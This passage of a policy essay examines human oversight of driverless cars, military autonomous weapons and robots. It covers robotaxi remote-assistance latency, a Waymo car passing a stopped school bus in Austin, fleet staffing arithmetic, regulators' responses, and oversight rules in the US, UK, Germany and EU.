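|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No figure | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
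| May Mobility | 100 to 140, worst case 500 | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Tesla | No figure | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Only a 2 mph emergency prompt |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 | United States | No |

Markey's office objects that each company seems to have chosen its own limit on delay. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

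The office also criticizes Waymo for using overseas staff. Waymo had argued that network quality matters more than distance, since its centers in Arizona and Michigan are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office replies, correctly, that Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher overseas than domestically, but the difference is a tenth of a second, in which a car at 25 miles per hour travels about one meter. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" in total, mostly because a person has to look at the scene and respond. In three seconds, the same car would travel more than 30 meters.

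Latency is a fairly poor measure of danger for remote assistance. A stopped car can wait for an answer, and a moving car has to drive safely until one arrives, whether that takes 3 seconds or 3.1. Aurora told Markey that if nobody answers, its truck should carry out a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Latency matters far more when a person is driving remotely. Tesla, the one company that allows this on public roads, gave no latency figure.

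Markey's office also worries about agents' qualifications. Around half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and need a Philippine driver's license rather than a US one. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and reserves collisions and other complex events for a US team. A person can learn those rules without a US license, but it would be reassuring to see how often each group gives a wrong answer. Waymo measures its agents' correctness but has not published the results.

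In 2025 Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance program. The auditors spent several days at one of the centers and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry consortium's best practice. That is evidence of proper training and procedures, but an agent who follows the procedures can still misread a picture.

### Advice and control

Tesla's remote operators normally help only when the car or a rider requests it. They can give advice, change the car's path or move it a short distance forward or back. As a last resort, they can drive the car themselves, which is teleoperation in the strict sense. They can take control only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles per hour, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this lets staff move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

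This seems a reasonable use of remote driving, because a stranded car can block an ambulance. At 10 miles per hour, though, a car with a total delay of half a second travels more than two meters before it responds to the operator's command. Tesla says its software checks connection quality before accepting any command, but nobody outside the company can judge whether that check is strict enough without a latency figure.

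Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to get from a lane on a high-speed road to the shoulder. As of February 2026, agents had used the tool only in training.

The rest of Waymo's remote assistance is advice, which Waymo says the car can reject. The company had told the Senate hearing that an agent's answer is just one more input. Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer, and the person pressing it is still driving. He argues that someone who tells a car the color of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and that the car may in effect drop from Level 4 to Level 2 until it gets an answer.

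The Level 2 comparison goes a bit far, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road the whole time, while a Waymo agent sees one scene for a few seconds and moves on to another car. If anything, the agent is less able to catch a mistake. Koopman's more useful point is that the public should ask whether the car and its remote assistants are safe enough together. This is compatible with Miller's view in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (2026) that people should talk about the partnership between humans and automated cars as something normal.

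None of these arrangements lets a remote worker catch a mistake the software has missed, except by luck. Tesla's operators can connect to a car only when internal software assigns it to them. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car requests help.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its software would not follow dangerous advice. The best public test of this took place in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The NTSB reconstructed it partly from a school bus's camera footage.

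At about 7:55 a.m., the bus had stopped to pick up students while heading west on a street with no median. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus illegally, only the Waymo had first stopped and sent a question to a person.

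These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. But the car was stopped, as the law required, until the agent wrongly answered "No". The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer, and it isn't clear what the car would have done without one.

Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance. This is fair, although the doubt applies much more to some kinds of advice than others. In the video Waymo gives as an example of a car rejecting advice, an agent suggests a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car's sensors can detect the cyclist, so the software can check the advice against sensor data. Motional and Zoox also say their cars reject guidance that conflicts with what the sensors detect.

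The Austin car queried a remote assistant because it was uncertain about the bus, so it had much less to check the answer against. Its collision avoidance couldn't help either, since the road ahead was probably clear. The law requires drivers to wait because a child might run out, and by the time a sensor detects the child, it may be too late to stop. A car can be very good at rejecting advice that would cause a collision and still accept a false statement about what the scene means.

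The software could at least weigh the agent's answer against its own estimate. Suppose the software estimates from camera images that there is a 90 percent chance the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1 percent of the time. In 1,000 situations like this, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly say "No" in 9 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and agents correctly say "No" in 99. The car therefore receives 108 "No" answers, of which 9, or one in twelve, are wrong. That is far too many for driving past children. Waymo has not published the Austin car's estimate or how its software combines such estimates with agents' answers.

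A mistaken "No" is also much more dangerous than a mistaken "Yes", because a car that passes a bus with its lights on could kill a child, while waiting for a bus with its lights off delays the car by perhaps half a minute. So "Yes" should be enough to keep the car where it is, but "No" should release it only if a second agent agrees or the car's cameras show that the lights are off and the arms are folded in.

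The case fits Markey's other concerns less well. His office asks whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and Waymo's typical latency from its US centers is 150 milliseconds. A picture delayed by that much would still have shown a bus with its stop arms out. The connection may have been much worse than usual that morning, but it seems more likely that the agent misread the picture or the question.

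Waymo judges its agents on correctness and speed, and says it instantly decertifies those who make mistakes until they have had more training. Speed matters when a car is blocking traffic, but very little when the car has stopped for a school bus and should stay there, and an agent who feels rushed may not look for the bus's stop arms. Retraining one agent would also leave in place a design in which one wrong answer from a remote agent can set a stopped car moving.

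### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

Waymo won't say how often its cars get help, but its published figures are enough to calculate an upper limit. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week.

That is about 43 cars per agent, more than twice the 15 to 20 that Cruise reported in 2023. But many of the cars are parked or charging at any moment. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If a car on the road averages 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are driving at once, or 23 per agent.

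Dividing the same 23,800 miles by 70 gives 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent works. An agent who spent 30 seconds on each request, with no gaps, could answer 120 an hour, so Waymo's staff could answer one request for every 2.8 miles driven. If each request took only 10 seconds, they could answer one about every mile. If agents spent a tenth of their shift on 30-second requests, they would answer one every 28 miles.

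So the public figures are consistent with a fleet that needs help every few minutes or less than once an hour. Waymo's staff could easily handle Cruise's rate of one session every four to five miles. Their real capacity is somewhat lower than calculated here, because the 70 staff include the collision team and some requests are only about whether a car is clean or occupied. Demand also varies with the time of day.

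Neither critics nor Waymo can therefore use the figure of 70 agents to show whether people are secretly running the cars or the cars hardly need anyone. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen substantially. It could support this by publishing the number of answered requests per thousand miles, the share that changed what the car did, and the share that agents got wrong.

### When the traffic lights went out

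An average also doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but cars sometimes sent requests to agents to confirm this. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that the surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, and the company suspended its service.

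Seventy agents who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute. If 500 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits more than three and a half minutes for an answer, even if every agent is free and has the right certification. Waymo can transfer work to another center if one fails, but that adds no capacity when all the centers are working and there are more requests than the agents can handle.

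The companies often say their cars can manage without remote assistance because a car that gets no answer can stop safely. That is true of one car at a quiet curb, but when dozens stop in the middle of a city during an emergency, they become a hazard for ambulances and everyone else. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when they are overloaded. This sensible rule works better when requests build up slowly than when the power goes out with cars already in traffic.

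Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. That should shorten the queue of confirmation requests, most of which were probably unnecessary. It also removes a human check at difficult intersections, so the company should examine how the cars behave there as well as how often they request confirmation.

### Crash rates

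The strongest argument for letting the software drive is that it seems to crash less than people do. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The company has also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

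These are Waymo's own comparisons, but the gap is large. Even if its human benchmark were twice as high as it should be, its cars would still have had 80 percent fewer serious crashes. The result also makes sense, because software does not get drunk, text or fall asleep. Putting a human driver back in every car would probably injure more people. The five other cars that passed the bus in Austin suggest that people are not very careful around school buses either.

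Waymo's 127 million miles are much too few to show how it compares with human drivers on fatal crashes alone. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, in a little over three trillion miles of driving. At that rate, human drivers would cause one or two deaths in 127 million miles.

The figures also provide little evidence about freeways. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, they would have reached 127 million around October, before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November.

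Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, such as the Austin car's. And they measure the cars together with their remote assistants, so they cannot show how much the assistants contribute. The assistants might be preventing many crashes or very few, or they might occasionally cause a risk that the car would have avoided. A company could find out by replaying recorded requests in simulation without the human's answer, at least where the outcome is clear.

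### School buses and the federal regulator

In October 2025, a news report led NHTSA to open an evaluation of Waymo's behavior around school buses. On September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of it and down the other side, close to children who were getting off. Austin's school district soon reported 19 incidents of its own and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were traveling to and from school. In a November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply.

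Most of these incidents may not have involved remote staff. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to software meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update released in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what others would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and said it caused no collisions.

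This update put the same fault into more than 3,000 cars, far more than one human driver's bad habit would affect. Waymo could also repair them all quickly, and it installed a correction across the fleet between November 5 and 17. When it filed the recall on December 10, it was recording a repair it had already designed, tested and installed. The district's lawyer wrote that five of the 19 violations came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

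NHTSA has much more power to get answers than a senator writing a letter. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to describe what remote assistants do around stopped school buses and how the car or the assistant decides that the car may go. It also required Waymo to provide the time of each request for remote help and all video of the assistants' involvement. Refusing could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

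On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The Austin case in January also came after the correction. Changing how a car judges whether it is in the way would not stop an agent from giving it a wrong answer, so the investigators will need to separate the car's errors from the agents' errors.

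The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the cars also drove more miles after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, when the fleet was driving two million miles a week. By February the fleet was driving four million miles a week. Suppose there were 20 incidents over the 18 million miles driven in those nine weeks, and 30 over the 80 million miles driven in the next 20 weeks of school. Most incidents would have come after the fix, even though the rate per mile had fallen by two-thirds.

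Those counts are invented because NHTSA keeps the real totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness catches the violation. Parents in Austin don't have the information they need to judge the repair, though NHTSA may.

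### Freeways and the state regulator

California's DMV responded much faster to a different problem. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back freeway traffic in the city (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). On November 11, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety.

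Waymo said the Burlingame incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway rides in the rest of the country too, although the order applied only in California. Waymo had been offering freeway rides in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars kept running on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week.

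Waymo's cars continue to drive past school buses while NHTSA investigates whether a year-old repair worked. The DMV, by contrast, took the cars off the freeway until Waymo shows that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV's approach protects people sooner, but if the evidence is slow to gather, it could also keep cars that are safer than human drivers off the road. Stopping the cars first seems right when road crews are working a few feet from traffic.

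Waymo's cars had also driven into freeway work zones in May. The company stopped its freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles and made corrections. It resumed the rides in late July, but the same kind of incident happened again in November. Whatever evidence supported the return in July did not predict how the cars would behave around a new closure, so the DMV should ask for tests on work zones that Waymo's engineers have not seen in advance.

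The statements from the DMV and Waymo that Popa quotes do not mention remote assistants. An assistant could have done little for a car that requested help late or not at all. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels almost 90 meters in the three seconds it might take a person to look and answer. Waymo says that remote assistance is not meant to help avoid collisions in real time. On a freeway, people have to exercise most of their control beforehand, by deciding whether the cars should be there.

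## 2012 to 2026: what laws and military rules require of the human

Governments can exercise some control over a machine before it goes into use by deciding what a person must be able to do. The Pentagon adopted such a rule for weapons in 2012, and regulators have since written others for driverless cars and robots. Nearly all of these rules require a capable person to have some role, but few limit how many machines that person may be responsible for.

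### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012, to make attacks on unintended targets rarer and less harmful. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, omits the word "human" from this definition, but the change means little because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

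The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, so a drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous even after its link fails. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself. The directive calls it operator-supervised if an operator can still stop it before it does unacceptable damage, as with the Patriot in automatic mode.

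An operator may also select a particular group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. Just Security describes a case that is hard to classify. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets. The answer can determine whether the weapon needs approval from senior officials.

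The directive may not cover software that picks targets for other weapons, because it excludes unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right.

### What "appropriate" human judgment means

Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of war and even between functions of the same weapon. A person can also exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding where, when, how and why to use a weapon, so a commander who sends a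 drone beyond radio contact could meet the requirement before launch.

This flexibility makes sense because a Patriot crew under missile attack has much less time to judge than a drone crew watching a convoy. But it also makes it hard to show that a weapon fails the standard, since no number or test defines how little human judgment is too little.

The directive sets firmer requirements for the conditions that make judgment possible. Trained operators must be able to understand the display, see the system's status and follow a clear procedure to switch functions on and off. A clearer display of status might have prevented the Patriot from shooting down the F-18 in 2003. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A drone without a link can only break off. The military services must certify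 that operators have the necessary training, but the directive sets no minimum time for an operator to decide.

The directive also contains a procedure for approving weapons that need no operator after activation, and the Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit them. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cites the directive to support the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe what US forces do, but the directive does not require it.

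### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

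Before development, the officials check the design, the test plans, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need results from realistic tests, a completed legal review and a demonstration that operators can exercise judgment with the system as built. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. Testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended.

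This check is meaningful because officials must see evidence before a machine gets more autonomy, and they can refuse. But many weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones such as drones with terminal guidance. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks and fire only at equipment, not people. The 2023 revision added a similar exemption for weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop a lethal version of the robot dog Spot. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review.

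The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) lists this waiver among the directive's loopholes.

Everyone who conducts the review works for the Pentagon, and the public learns very little about it. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson said in 2019 that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to go through the review. In 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders cannot tell whether the military built nothing in those first seven years that needed a review or whether the exemptions covered everything it built.

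Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report to them every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The newest requirement, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, is a notice within 30 days of a waiver that explains the waiver, describes the weapon and estimates how long the waiver will last. The committees may therefore learn of a waiver only after the weapon is in use, and parts of the notice can be classified.

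### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year afterward.

The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, and calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be tested, reliable and controllable. "Controllability" here means the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it as needed. A person on the loop could do this without approving each attack. Commanders remain accountable. Suppliers may not keep any means of disabling a system that troops depend on. An off switch controlled by a company would be dangerous in a battle, but without one, a supplier that discovers a serious fault can only warn the military.

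A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that American forces depend on bases and airspace in other countries and could lose access after an accident there, so an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He asked how the new text would prevent this, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and who was responsible for limiting harm to civilians. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

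Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first. The Army's cuts to Patriot training suggest that this trust can be misplaced. Gallego's letter could address only what the revision might contain.

No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it. If it has changed the directive, the defense committees should already know. The 2023 version is therefore the best available guide to the rules, though it may be outdated.

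*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters that would bring together the military's drone programs and begin operating by October 1, 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation that the headquarters' organizers want, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

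### Proposals in Congress and at the UN

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgment but defines the human's role in more detail, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it and record how it selected targets. The bill would also write the existing review process into law and ban autonomous systems from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

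A person probably could not supervise or stop a drone that flies without a link. The requirement could therefore rule out such drones, or the Pentagon could interpret supervision loosely enough to include decisions made before launch. In either case, records of target selection would help investigators if those records survived the attack.

Another provision would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The near misses would give some idea of how often people or software almost make a mistake like the one in Uruzgan. The bill would also require a study of how AI affects the skills soldiers need to retain, a concern Bainbridge raised long ago. But the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check that weapons work under realistic conditions, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

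None of this is law yet, as far as public records show. A Senate vote to open debate on the bill failed on July 14, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), with 50 in favor and 46 against when 60 votes were needed. The House appears to have passed its own version on July 22. When it left committee, that version asked the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues but gave it more discretion. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no text agreed by both chambers.

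International rules are at an earlier stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. About 30 countries, not including the United States, want a ban. On November 21, 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The agreement does not yet impose any requirements on people who operate weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

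### Remote staff for driverless cars

The rules for driverless cars are more specific about the remote operator. Since 2018, California has required companies that test driverless cars to maintain a communication link between the car and a remote operator. The operator must hold the right class of driver's license, complete the company's training, and be able to check the car's status and talk to passengers. Companies certify that they meet these conditions when they apply for a permit, and the DMV can suspend the permit, as it did with Cruise.

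Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, added duties that took effect on July 1, 2026. Companies must equip their cars with a device that lets police and firefighters speak to a remote person. If police or firefighters declare an emergency area closed, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The DMV's new regulations, announced in April 2026, also give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency responders. These time limits should help when a car blocks a fire engine, but they would not have helped in Austin, where the agent responded to the car's query with the wrong answer.

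The US government has no comparable standard for remote staff. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate remote assistance because companies' policies and qualifications varied widely. He accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. His letter created no duty for the companies. Markey's Stay in Your Lane Act, a 2025 bill, would restrict automated vehicles to the conditions for which their makers designed them. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is safe enough.

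Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car does not count as driving itself if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings, even remotely, with a view to immediate intervention. A company therefore cannot get a self-driving car authorized by relying on someone to catch its mistakes. The car has to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. If nobody inside is responsible for it, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the trip. The government planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with permits for small passenger services available from spring 2026.

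Germany has separate rules for assisting a car remotely and for driving it. A 2021 law requires a Level 4 car to have a "technical supervisor", who does not have to watch it continuously. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first reach a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a maneuver and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor can approve or reject the maneuver, and can switch off the driving system at any time. The design is sound for remote assistance, although a supervisor can still misread the data.

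Since December 1, 2025, a German ordinance has also allowed teleoperation on public roads for a five-year trial period. The remote operator is legally the driver, and the vehicle may operate only in an approved area.

UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply to cars that keep their lane on highways, is one of the few rules that specify how long the human has to respond. The car must check that the driver is available. After signalling the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. National authorities test for this before the car goes on sale. Ten seconds may still be too short for a driver who has not been watching.

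The regulation assumes that someone is in the driver's seat. The UN's vehicle-rules forum scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation that includes driverless cars and relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and reports from road use. Even if the forum approved it, it could not take effect before 2027 because such regulations need at least six months' notice.

### Robots in Europe

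The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, has the most concrete requirement for robots that move by themselves. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor an accurate view of its movements and alerts the supervisor to danger. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

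That last requirement would prevent a warehouse robot from carrying on after it lost contact with the control room. However, it applies to a function of the machine, so it does not guarantee that anyone is watching the screen. Manufacturers generally assess their own products, but an outside body must assess safety components that keep learning by themselves.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has more detailed provisions on the human overseer. People who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties come close to the five requirements for meaningful oversight.

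The human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act may not apply to many robots. The Act excludes purely military systems, leaves cars mainly to vehicle regulations, and counts AI in a product as high-risk only if it affects safety and the product needs an outside assessment. The requirements were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products. A provisional deal that EU negotiators reached in May 2026 would move those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It would also exclude machinery from the Act's direct requirements because machinery has its own rules. Article 14 would then be mostly a model for robot makers rather than a law they must follow.

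### When the machine stays the same

These rules mostly take effect when someone develops, sells or changes a machine. An organization can weaken oversight without doing any of these, for example by collecting recordings of its operators to train a system that will replace them, or by putting each operator in charge of more machines.

The Pentagon's directive requires further testing when a weapon is changed after its initial operational tests, to check that critical safety features still work. Installing software trained on recordings of pilots counts as such a change, but collecting the recordings does not. If an autonomous weapon has already passed the senior review, officials must review it again when its algorithms differ substantially from those they approved. The directive does not require anyone to check whether the recordings included the reasons pilots called off attacks.

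The AI Act is stricter about data. Developers of high-risk systems must keep track of where their training data came from and, if it is personal, the original reason for collecting it. EU data protection law separately limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes. Personal data includes an operator's recorded voice but not a truly anonymous log of joint angles. If a developer describes planned retraining in its first assessment, the retraining does not require another one. So a robot maker may have to account for an operator's recordings without anyone reviewing what happens to the operator's job of watching the robot.

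An increase in the number of drones per operator is even easier to miss. Suppose each drone in a group suggests one target every two minutes. An operator has up to two minutes for each decision with one drone, but only six seconds with 20. In both cases the operator selects every target, so the drones remain semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. The directive does require commanders to use weapons in line with their testing and training. If the testers assumed four drones per operator, using 20 would arguably break the rule, but the directive does not require testers to set a maximum.

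The car and robot rules have much the same gap, except when a person is driving. Too few staff could make a company miss California's 30-second limit, but that limit covers calls from emergency responders, not requests sent by the cars. An overloaded operator might lack the "support" that the AI Act requires, although a regulator would have to establish that case by case. Under most of the rules below, a company could therefore halve the attention each machine gets without needing new approval.

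| Rule and status | Stage | What the human must be able to do | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text; revision due September 2026 not public) | Development, fielding and use of weapons | Exercise "appropriate" judgment; switch functions on and off | Realistic tests, legal review, training | Pentagon officials; Congress gets notices |
| California rules (updated 2026) | Driverless testing and service | Check the car's status; talk to passengers and emergency crews | Company certification | DMV |
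| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (being phased in) | Authorization and service | Detect and deal with problems when nobody in the car is responsible | Safety equal to a careful, competent driver | Government regulators |
| Germany's 2021 law (in force) | Level 4 service | Approve or refuse maneuvers; switch off the driving system | Approval of vehicle and area | Federal and state authorities |
| Germany's remote driving ordinance (trial since December 2025) | Teleoperation | Drive the vehicle | Approval of vehicle and area | German authorities |
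| UN Regulation No. 157 (in force) | Before sale | Take over on request | Vehicle tests | National approval authorities |
| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 20, 2027) | Before sale | See, stop, start or move the machine to safety | Safety assessment | Manufacturer, or an outside body for some products |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (August 2028 for products under the May 2026 deal, which excludes machinery) | Before sale and during use | Understand, override and stop the system | Technical documents and logs | Providers, outside assessors and national authorities |

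## Checkpoints that could keep oversight working

Most of the laws and military rules for these machines assume that a capable person can catch a machine's mistakes. If nobody can, requiring human oversight may do harm by making an unsafe machine look acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this objection to 41 policies on software that helps officials make decisions such as whom to release before trial.

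### When a human overseer makes a bad system acceptable

Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve everything. Discretion does not help much, because people are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Police in London believed that live facial recognition was right three times as often as it was. American judges regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. Several policies recommend explaining the software's output to the overseer, but explanations can make people more likely to trust wrong advice.

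Green also argues that these policies shift blame onto junior staff. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective could have investigated better, but the people who chose the system were more to blame.

Green does not want to remove people from these decisions, but an agency would first have to justify in writing that the software suits the decision at all. It would also have to test the planned oversight in experiments with ordinary people and then with the staff who would do the job. Green would assume that the oversight does not work until the agency has evidence that it does. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts has a similar process for surveillance technology,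 in which city departments publish a report and the City Council decides after a public meeting.

### The case for keeping a veto

The value of a veto seems to depend heavily on what the person can see. Much of Green's evidence comes from people second-guessing a statistical prediction, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge has little way of knowing which of these predictions are wrong, but a remote operator who sees a robot pushing against a wheelchair knows something the robot has missed, and can see at once whether stopping it helped. Even among Green's examples, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

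How a checkpoint should work also depends on what happens if the person is wrong. An operator who stops a delivery robot unnecessarily delays a customer by a few minutes, whereas the remote agent in Austin released a car that was already safely stopped. Any one person should be able to stop a machine where stopping is safe, but a dangerous restart should need approval from more than one person.

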